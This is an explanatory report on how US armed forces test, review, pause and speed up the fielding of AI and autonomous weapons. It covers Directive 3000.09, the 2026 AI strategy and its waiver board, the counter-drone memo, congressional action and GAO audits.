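# Pacing, testing and pause mechanisms in the military adoption of AI

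## How military AI reaches the field and where it can be stopped

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to recognise objects, sort intelligence, plan operations and guide weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs that help officers make decisions date from the 1970s. In the 1990s, American planners used an AI program to schedule the transport of troops and supplies. Newer systems use machine learning, in which developers train a model on large numbers of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates of the world's military spending on AI of $4.6 billion in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, with $38.8 billion expected by 2028.

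A model trained on pictures of tanks contains no written rule for what a tank is, so people can only check it by testing it. Armed forces put new weapons through a series of tests and reviews, and an official can halt the process at most of these steps. The United States has published its procedure in unusual detail, so it is the easiest to follow step by step. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) runs it. Since September 2025, the administration has also called the department the Department of War.

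### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and decision support

The Pentagon's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, provides the usual definitions. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on a ship's deck, fits that definition. Once sailors switch it to automatic, it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles on its own, though the sailors can override it.

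A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that a human has selected, even if it guides itself to them. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives the example of the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine. A person picks the target, and the drone can carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final dive.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets but does not fire weapons, and a human decides whether to strike. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, merges data from satellites, radars and social media, and its vision models detect and track vehicles and buildings. According to Mishra and colleagues, Ukraine used it during the liberation of Kherson to locate Russian troops for long-range strikes.

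Under the directive, the same drone with the same camera can be autonomous or not, depending on its instructions. An operator who sends a weapon against one particular formation of tanks has selected a target group, but a weapon sent against any tank of a certain model is autonomous because the operator has not selected a group. Transformer reported in March 2026 that no weapon in use was yet fully autonomous. That is hard to reconcile with Phalanx unless "fully" means more than the directive's definition requires, such as long endurance and a choice among many kinds of target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap. Reviews depend on how a system is labeled. The directive covers only weapons, so a program that only proposes targets falls outside it, even if many strikes follow from its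 proposals.

### Wrong targets and friction

A false positive is a civilian, friendly or otherwise wrong object that the system labels a target. A false negative is a real target that the system misses. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 100 military vehicles and 900 civilian ones, and the model labels 90 of the military vehicles and 45 of the civilian ones as targets. It has made 10 false negatives and 45 false positives. Testers summarise such a result using recall, the share of real targets that the model found (here 90 per cent), and precision, the share of its labels that were right (here 90 out of 135, or two thirds). Developers can require a higher confidence score before the model reports a target, which means fewer civilian vehicles are hit but more military ones are missed. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better model.

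Both rates depend on conditions, and conditions in war are bad. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called this problem friction in *On War* (1832). Friction covers everything that makes operations go worse than planned, including jamming, weather, damage, deception, missing or stale information, fatigue and haste. It also affects the people in the system. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that investigators concluded Aegis had worked as designed and the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. It attributes the error to too little preparation for degraded conditions.

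### One drone, from requirement to software update

An army might want to send a small attack drone over a stretch of road, where it would recognise armoured vehicles with its camera and dive on them without waiting for human confirmation.

The army first writes down what the drone must do. A requirement such as "recognise enemy vehicles in all conditions" gives testers nothing to measure, and the Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists vague and untestable requirements among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems. The army's leaders can reject the idea at this point if they judge it unlawful or technically infeasible. Because the drone would be autonomous, three senior Pentagon officials must also approve it before formal development. They can refuse if the design leaves commanders too little judgement over the use of force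 or takes too little account of the risk to bystanders.

Next the maker collects and labels pictures of vehicles. The Pentagon's manual for operational testers, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), distinguishes four sets of data: one to train the model, one to tune it, one that developers and testers share, and an independent set that the developers never see. The independent set is the real test of the model, so if the training pictures show clean tanks in summer, it should include muddy tanks under nets in the snow. The check at this stage is mostly internal. The programme manager, who runs the purchase, can keep the model in training until it reaches the required scores, or reject data that do not resemble the place where the drone will fly.

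The maker and then government engineers carry out developmental testing next, in simulation and on test ranges. According to the guidebook, components whose workings can't be inspected perform unpredictably in untested situations, so the engineers look for angles, lighting or decoys that make recognition fail. An official called the milestone decision authority decides whether a programme may move to its next phase, and can hold back a drone that misses its requirements. The Pentagon's research and engineering office supplies an independent analysis for the programmes it oversees, but it can only advise on all except the largest.

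Lawyers meanwhile examine whether forces could use the drone lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct this review. The United States never ratified the protocol but requires a review under its own rules. The lawyers might object that the drone cannot tell an army truck from an ambulance, or they might approve it only for places that civilians have left.

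In operational testing, soldiers instead of engineers fly the drone against people playing an enemy who hides, jams signals and lays out decoys. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plans of major programmes and of others under the office's oversight, and can reject a plan that is too easy. The director also judges whether testing has shown that the risk of failure is low enough. An unfavourable judgement gives the people who decide on fielding a reason to refuse, but does not itself ground the drone.

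Those people again include three senior officials, who now have test results and a completed legal review. All three must agree, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives their review for urgent military need.

Once units have the drone, the power to stop it passes to commanders and operators. A commander can ground it if crews lack training or if jamming is heavier than it was in testing. An operator may be able to call off a single attack if the design allows it and the radio link holds.

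A few weeks later the maker sends a new version of the recognition model, trained on footage from the front. The drone is nominally the same but may behave differently, since retraining can improve recognition of one vehicle and worsen it for another. Testers must check that the update has not degraded critical safety features. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment sends the drone back to the senior officials, but they get the chance to refuse it only if someone notices that the change is substantial and raises it.

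### Three levels of pause

A pause mechanism is any means of temporarily stopping an engagement, a fielded system or a programme.

An operator or the weapon's own software can abort an engagement in seconds. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. Mishra and colleagues describe automated warning systems that pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. If a fault makes a drone attack a bus, an abort spares the bus but leaves the fault in every other drone of the type.

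A commander or a service can suspend a fielded system by ordering units to stop using it until engineers have found the cause of a fault. This may take days or much longer, and the units go without the weapon in the meantime. Officials can also pause a programme by halting development or purchases. A pause can last months, and it doesn't stop units from using weapons already delivered unless someone suspends those as well.

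### Routes into use

Few systems go through every stage of adoption at the same pace, and some skip most of the stages. Kreps sorts military adoption of AI into sanctioned programmes, experiments in exercises, informal "shadow" use, and updates made during a war. Urgent purchases and commercial models deserve separate treatment because they avoid different checks.

Formal programmes pass through the most control points and are under pressure to do so faster. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year. In September 2026 the Pentagon created Project Agincourt, a plan for a future command for autonomous warfare. Its managers are to try out a new purchasing method that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare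 Through Project Agincourt*. On this route, the time for operational testing and for retesting updates tends to shrink.

Exercises and experiments let soldiers try a tool before anyone has approved it for war. During Talisman Sabre 2025, allied forces used ConductorOS, a decision-support tool from the company BigBear.ai, in live-fire, amphibious and air operations. The directive defines fielding as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", so a weapon can be tried in an exercise before it has the approval required for fielding. This is sensible, because weapons need to be tested before they are approved. It becomes a problem if a unit keeps the tool afterwards and treats a successful exercise as an operational test. Kreps warns that such results can overstate readiness when the exercise lacked the stress of a real opponent.

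In urgent wartime purchases, officials field systems first and finish the paperwork later. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones sets a ten-day target for legal reviews once lawyers have the necessary information. It also directs approvers to issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Full operational testing is the step most likely to be delayed or skipped. Training and written procedures can also lag. India deployed its Akashteer air-defence network in 2024 before it had fully settled the procedures for using it. Once systems are in the field, updates arrive quickly. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield data system, pushed changes to the live software within days while units were using it in combat.

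Informal use bypasses every control point, because a unit starts using a commercial or open-source tool it finds useful without a formal requirement, testing or legal review. Ukrainian soldiers adopted WhatsApp and Telegram this way. The apps were convenient for coordination but leaked information about their users, and the government banned Telegram from state-issued devices in September 2024. A soldier can just as easily paste an intelligence summary into a public chatbot. Commanders also cannot suspend a tool if they do not know their soldiers are using it.

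Commercial models reach the forces through official channels, but their makers' releases set the pace. The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) requires that the latest models reach military users within 30 days of public release. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, notes that the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, in late August 2026. American forces also used Anthropic's model Claude in the campaign against Iran, according to Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026). This route lacks operational testing. The 2024 testing manual expressly excludes generative AI, which includes these models, until test procedures for it mature. Even if the procedures existed, a 30-day deadline would leave little time for such tests.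 The maker is one extra control point on this route, because it can refuse certain uses by contract. Under the strategy, the Pentagon aims to remove this control by putting "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services.

### The case for speed and the case for caution

People who want fewer checks point to the harm done by delay. Laser-guided bombs were technically workable in Vietnam well before forces used them widely, and Kreps blames the lag on slow testing, rivalry between services and slow changes in doctrine. The Pentagon's AI strategy treats military AI as a race and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under the strategy, forces would learn by using the systems, with feedback from operators within days. An April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine raises the possibility that fast wars and capable adversaries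 will require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. There is also a humanitarian argument that if AI identifies targets better than tired people do, delay keeps the worse method in use.

The other side answers that nobody knows whether a system identifies targets better until someone has tested it under realistic conditions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called frontier AI "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). Untested systems also lose their users' trust. A crew that has watched a drone dive on a friendly truck will switch it off or check every target by hand, which removes the promised speed. Jin and Kapusta (2025), of the Pentagon and the research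 organisation MITRE, accept the aim of swift fielding and propose continuous checks throughout a system's life so that haste doesn't hide critical risks or undermine trust.

Forces can learn from some mistakes in the field more easily than from others. If a drone loses its signal and crashes, its crew knows by the evening. A false positive is harder to see. If the drone destroys a farmer's truck and the unit records an enemy vehicle, the error enters the data as a success, and the next version of the model may learn from it. Testers on a range know what every object is, so they can catch errors that weeks of combat would miss. But they can also spend months testing a defensive system while the drones it should have shot down kill soldiers. The risk of shortening a review also depends on the system. A drone that hunts vehicles on a public road endangers far more bystanders while its operators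 learn than a gun that fires only at small aircraft over a military base.

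## US rules on review, and the orders to shorten them

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets stricter rules for a drone that hunts vehicles on a public road than for a gun that defends a base. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The directive requires realistic testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and some autonomous ones also need senior review, an extra approval by top Pentagon officials. It is policy, not law, so the Pentagon's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress. In 2026, they and the president issued a series of orders to speed up the military's adoption of AI.

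### Which weapons need senior review

Senior review is the default for an autonomous weapon. A drone whose software includes an option to choose its own targets needs the approval even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode that operators use most of the time. The same goes for an ordinary weapon that engineers have made autonomous. The directive then exempts four classes:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
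- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against time-critical or saturation attacks, which come too fast or in too great numbers for people to handle one by one;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example a beam that disables an engine's electronics.

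The supervised defensive weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. An operator must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to react. Phalanx, the automatic gun on Navy ships, fits this description.

The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. If a unit put a base-defence gun on a truck and sent it to attack vehicles, the gun would need senior review, and the directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its exempt role without specific approval. Some defensive uses are borderline. A single slow drone that hovers over a base to take photographs is not a saturation attack and may not be a time-critical one, so a gun that shoots down such drones without an operator's decision might need senior review.

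Under the directive, Pentagon purchasing rules must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt from review, before formal development and again before fielding. The services initially decide whether a weapon is exempt. A working group from the policy, legal, testing and other offices advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

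The Congressional Research Service says senior review also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 text exempts those that have no autonomous mode. The confusion may come from the older version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), whose review guidelines covered "certain autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems".

### Two rounds of approval

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer, take part in both rounds of review. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the round before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the round before fielding. Formal development begins fairly late, at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review for others, so engineers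 can build and try early prototypes before senior officials have approved the weapon.

In the first round, the officials must verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and makes the weapon break off or ask for input when it cannot attack as intended. They also check the protections against tampering and hacking, and the plans for testing under realistic conditions and following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Lawyers must have finished a preliminary legal review.

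In the second round, officials must verify that, in demonstrations, the interface, training and written procedures have enabled commanders to exercise judgement and obey the law of war. Testers must have assessed the weapon's performance against possible enemy action, and lawyers must have completed their review. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Two other requirements in the directive matter especially for machine learning. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and monitoring must be in place to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way units use the weapon.

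None of these requirements sets a numerical limit. The directive tells officials to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, but defines this as reducing the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly not as reducing it to the lowest possible level. It gives no maximum rate of false positives. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which could fill the gap. A 2018 American government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defends the flexibility of the word "appropriate" because the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons and situations. This is a fair point, since an error rate that is tolerable over open sea could be disastrous over a city. But without thresholds in the text, it is very hard for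 an outsider to show that officials approved a weapon they should have refused.

### Changed systems and waivers

The directive has one rule for retesting a changed weapon and another for sending it back to the senior officials. The retesting rule is broader because it covers every change after initial operational testing. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a search mode, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order tests of how it behaves in that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

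A modified weapon must go through both rounds of approval again if it differs so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, environments or expected enemy countermeasures all count. The directive does not define how large a difference requires new approval. Retraining a recognition model may change millions of its parameters, but a programme manager could still call the change small if the average test score barely moves.

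Suppose enemy troops start hanging heated panels on farm trailers to imitate tank engines. The directive requires the service that owns the drone to watch for such changes in enemy tactics and decide whether the drone needs more tests. It does not clearly require a new senior review, because nobody has modified the drone.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgent military need or set an end date for waivers. The waiver clause covers only the two rounds of approval, not the separate section on testing or the services' duty to conduct legal reviews. A drone with a waiver must still be tested, but units can fly it without three senior officials first confirming that the tests took place and supported its use.

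### What is known about the review in practice

According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had yet needed senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon of the kind that requires it, or perhaps programmes had designed and described their weapons to fit an exemption. Later reports do not show which explanation is right. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process or would do so. The Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NDTV reported this year that a Pentagon official said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is true, the count may still be zero. But Phalanx does select targets, so the official's statement can be true only if Phalanx's older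 automation does not count as AI.

Congress is entitled to know more than the public. The Congressional Research Service lists three recent laws that require the Pentagon to report to Congress. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain why it was made. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

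### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews of it. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version in early December 2026. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it, since the law requires notice to Congress rather than to the public, and the Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

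The presidential memorandum directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test systems rigorously and adopt only those that people can monitor and correct. It calls for standard test methods within 120 days. It also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. This stops a supplier from cutting troops off from a tool in mid-battle, but it also means a supplier cannot switch off a system on its own if it discovers a dangerous fault.

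A new version of the directive would not have to be weaker. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision had made a vague procedure usable by adding a flow chart and a working group, but had not added major limits on autonomous weapons. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought the revision was meant to tell commanders and project managers that they could go ahead. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants stricter rules, found that the revision did not adequately address the ethical, legal and security risks. Tan would keep the basic definitions but update them.

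### The January 2026 AI strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The strategy sets a 30-day deadline for new commercial models. To meet it, the Chief Digital and AI Office must agree on a delivery schedule with the companies, and the ability to keep to that schedule becomes a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy. A company that needs longer for military testing is therefore at a disadvantage in competing for the contract, so there is pressure to shorten testing even before any official has to decide whether to skip a test.

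The models are meant for military operations as well as office work. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. An agent that only proposes targets falls outside Directive 3000.09, so the 30-day goal applies to it without the delay of a senior review.

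The strategy orders officials to measure speed of deployment, speed of operations, use of the systems and their effect on missions. It includes no measure of wrong targets or failures in testing. The strategy also calls for projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement". That approach is better suited to a program that schedules repairs than to one that picks targets.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". The strategy lists test and evaluation, certification, contracting and permission to run software on military networks among the things that can block fast fielding. The same under secretary oversees developmental testing and must approve autonomous weapons before formal development. This arrangement puts one office in charge of both judging the evidence and removing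 the requirements to produce it, though an official who understands the tests is also well placed to spot redundant ones.

### What the board can waive

Some checks are statutory, meaning that Congress has written them into law. Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, has long barred major weapons programmes from going beyond low-rate production until they complete initial operational testing. Most of the other checks are policy. They rest only on a directive, an instruction or a memo, so they are non-statutory however strict their wording.

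| Check | What it rests on | Can a waiver of non-statutory requirements reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial operational testing of major programmes before full production | Statute | No |
| Existence of the operational testing director's office | Statute | No |
| Developmental and operational testing of smaller autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 and other policy | Yes, on the strategy's wording |
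| Retesting after updates | Directive 3000.09 and other policy | Yes, on the strategy's wording |
| Senior review | Directive 3000.09 | Yes, on the strategy's wording; the deputy secretary can also waive it |
| Legal weapons review | Pentagon directives | The review, yes; the law of war itself, no |
| Ethical principles for AI | Pentagon memos and Directive 3000.09 | Yes, on the strategy's wording |
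| Notice to Congress of changes and waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Statute | No |

The law protects operational testing best for large purchases. A fighter aircraft or a missile-defence system counts as a major programme, but a cheap attack drone may not. Policy alone might then require the drone's operational testing, even though the drone may well have the newest recognition software. Legal protections can also weaken in practice. The law preserves the testing director's office, but it did not stop Hegseth from cutting the office's staff in 2025.

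Policies also differ in how binding they are. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in October 2026 that projects did not always follow the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). According to the same article, the audit's director noted that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 is more binding than a memo, but it is not a statute.

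It is less clear whether the board can lawfully use its power on Directive 3000.09. The directive has its own waiver procedure, which requires urgent military need and a decision by the deputy secretary. The strategy neither includes nor exempts the directive by name. As worded, the board's authority covers every requirement not set by statute, and it comes from the secretary, who outranks the deputy. But a lawyer could argue that a general power to clear obstacles doesn't override a specific procedure for weapons that choose their own targets.

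The answer also affects what Congress learns. The Congressional Research Service describes the 2026 defence act as requiring notice to Congress of waivers "issued under" the directive. If the board skipped a test on its own authority, the Pentagon might argue that this was not such a waiver. The strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions.

### Whether the strategy dropped human judgement

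The strategy's public text does not repeal or amend the requirement for human judgement over the use of force, which still stands in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch has nonetheless read the strategy as dropping the requirement. The text's six pages on AI in war, including the kill chain, never mention human judgement or the directive. The strategy also has a classified annex, which could affect the requirement.

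Other parts of the strategy give this reading some support. Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the demand for "any lawful use" terms, which led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, implied that the Pentagon would reassess its own earlier restraints. So the requirement survived the strategy, but officials have orders to reconsider it and a board may have the power to waive it.

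In its April targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. The doctrine says that reliance on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Asked about the doctrine, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

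### Faster approval in practice: defences against drones

The memo on defences against drones that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows in more detail how the Pentagon shortens reviews. For example, the commander of an air base near a town might want an automatic gun that the Army has already cleared for a desert outpost.

The commander needs several approvals, and each must now have a responsible owner, a deadline and an escalation route. The legal review has a ten-day target. For permission to connect the gun to military networks, the memo ordered a single department-wide process within 30 days, to cut approval times from months to days or weeks. Safety reviewers may not repeat the Army's review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov reports that approvers must also use documentation from other services and federal agencies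 to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat. The base can use the gun under an interim approval while officials complete the longer-term paperwork.

An official who refuses must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the commander must notify the secretary's office. These rules appear in the Pentagon's announcement of the memo, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduces in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

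Much of this is sensible. Two services gain little from testing the same gun twice in the same conditions, and an official who leaves a request unanswered for months has made a decision without taking responsibility for it. The difficulty is deciding which changes are "material". An outpost in the desert may have empty skies, while a base near a town has police helicopters, light aircraft and children's drones flying nearby. The safety reviewer can treat the town as a material change and repeat the review. But a refusal requires a signed explanation and goes up to the task force, while the announcement lists no matching duty to explain an approval, which gives an unsure official a reason to approve.

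Hegseth issued a corrected version on 5 November. It instructs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrections concern the lawyers' role. The September version gave a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems a part in coordinating legal support and a review before fielding. The November version removes that role and sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force responsible for getting the weapons into use. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

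The memo does not change the rules on when forces may shoot down a drone, and it does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. Under the memo, buying or delivering a system counts as a success only once trained operators can use it lawfully and safely.

The memo also does not waive senior review. Many automatic guns that defend bases are already exempt from that review because they are supervised and target materiel. The main protections for these guns are the ordinary tests, safety checks and legal reviews, and the memo shortens the last two. A gun without the exemption, perhaps because its makers intend it to shoot down lone surveillance drones, would still need both rounds of senior approval.

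### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon has a strong reason to hurry with drone defences, because unauthorised drones have recently flown over American bases in growing numbers, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. Hegseth calls small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time". Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson for the task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

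The strategy's argument for general-purpose AI is broader: models improve so quickly that forces should not work with versions that are months old, and the side that learns fastest will win. The White House adds that earlier administrations burdened adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors developed military AI with little regard for human oversight. Even supporters of legal reviews see a problem with their pace. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) observes that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can, and looks for ways to improve weapons reviews.

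Critics reply that haste can weaken the military as well as endanger lives. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline for rewriting the directive. He warned that if an American weapon hit a host country's civilians or an ally's soldiers, that country might restrict or revoke US use of its bases or airspace. An enemy could try to cause such an incident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Gallego asked the Pentagon to say by 26 June whether it had assessed this danger and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

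The letter offers no evidence that an enemy has tried this, but the mechanism is plausible and weakens the claim that speed always favours the faster side. An enemy can exploit an undiscovered weakness in a new system, and fielding the system everywhere at once makes that weakness more valuable.

The two sides also tend to argue about speed without distinguishing weapons that have already been tested from new commercial models. The drone-defence memo saves time largely by reusing evidence, so a second service can rely on existing tests of a gun instead of starting again. A new commercial model has little evidence to reuse, because tests of last year's version apply to a different model and outside users have had the new one for less than a month when the deadline arrives. The Pentagon's reasons for speed are strongest when a weapon with a test record is used against a known threat, and they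 apply poorly to a model without such a record.

### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress can put a requirement beyond the board's reach by making it law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual act that sets much of the Pentagon's policy. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). If the provision became law, the principle of human authority would no longer depend on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

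The committee's text also includes an incident repository, which would let testers compare failures across units. For example, two strikes on farm vehicles in different places could reveal the same software fault. The repository would miss errors that units recorded as successes, unless someone later checked what the weapon had hit.

Even with committee approval, these provisions become law only if the House and Senate agree on one text that includes them and the president signs it. In early December 2026, it was still unclear what would happen to them in the final bill.

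The same Senate text would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. National Law Review reports that section 917 would give it a budget line, dedicated careers and authority over operational testing. In October, only the Senate's version of the bill included the provision. Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Project Agincourt is preparing, is similar but would give the command more power over purchasing. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for the command in the defence bill was uncertain.

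The Pentagon is going ahead with an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that schedules talks with Congress by the end of December, the choice of a commander by 7 January and initial operations by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind must be authorised by statute. According to National Law Review, however, the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. This second account is more convincing because it cites the specific provision.

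A command that tests the weapons it wants has a conflict of interest, because its officers would have promised to field them by a certain date. But those officers would also know better than a distant testing office what troops need, and they could run realistic trials quickly. Even without the Senate provision, National Law Review expects a joint task force for autonomous warfare to handle operational testing, training and deployment together. The Army alone plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal 2028, so testers will have many decisions to make.

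If Congress does not pass the legislation sought for the project, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the November memo. The secretary cannot delegate a power to ignore a statute, so major programmes would still need the operational tests that the law requires. But the secretary could give the new command authority over checks required only by policy, without a vote in Congress.

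## Audits of whether US reviews and tests take place

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has published several reports since late 2025 on how the Pentagon tests weapons and oversees AI. Its auditors read policies and contracts, send questionnaires and interview officials. They can establish whether a policy requires a test, whether an office has staff and whether a committee meets. They don't fly drones over a range and count the mistakes, so these audits can't measure how often a system picks a wrong target. A programme with perfect paperwork may still have a poor model, and if a programme with no paperwork has a good one, nobody has the evidence to know it.

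The auditors also depend on the Pentagon for documents, some of which are secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) examined how the department handles GAO's requests for information. It recommended that officials agree on procedures with GAO for requests that involve highly sensitive material.

### Ten AI uses out of 378

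A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill asked GAO to review how the Pentagon carries out its guidance on "responsible AI". The guidance began with ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. A May 2021 memo turned them into six broad tenets, and a plan published in 2022, called the Pathway, set out 64 pieces of work. One stated purpose was speed, on the theory that troops adopt a tool sooner if they trust it.

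For *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components (military services, defence agencies and similar bodies) about one use of AI each. The ten uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, and a photo caption in WJCT News' version of the KJZZ article also mentions counter-camouflage. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials told GAO that the true number was probably higher.

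GAO's sample covered only ten of 378 cases, and GAO warned that it cannot show how widely the findings apply. The proportions among the ten may not hold for all 378. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, though GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026. The survey closed almost five months before Hegseth signed the January 2026 AI strategy, so the answers can't show how the strategy affected oversight.

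All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight.

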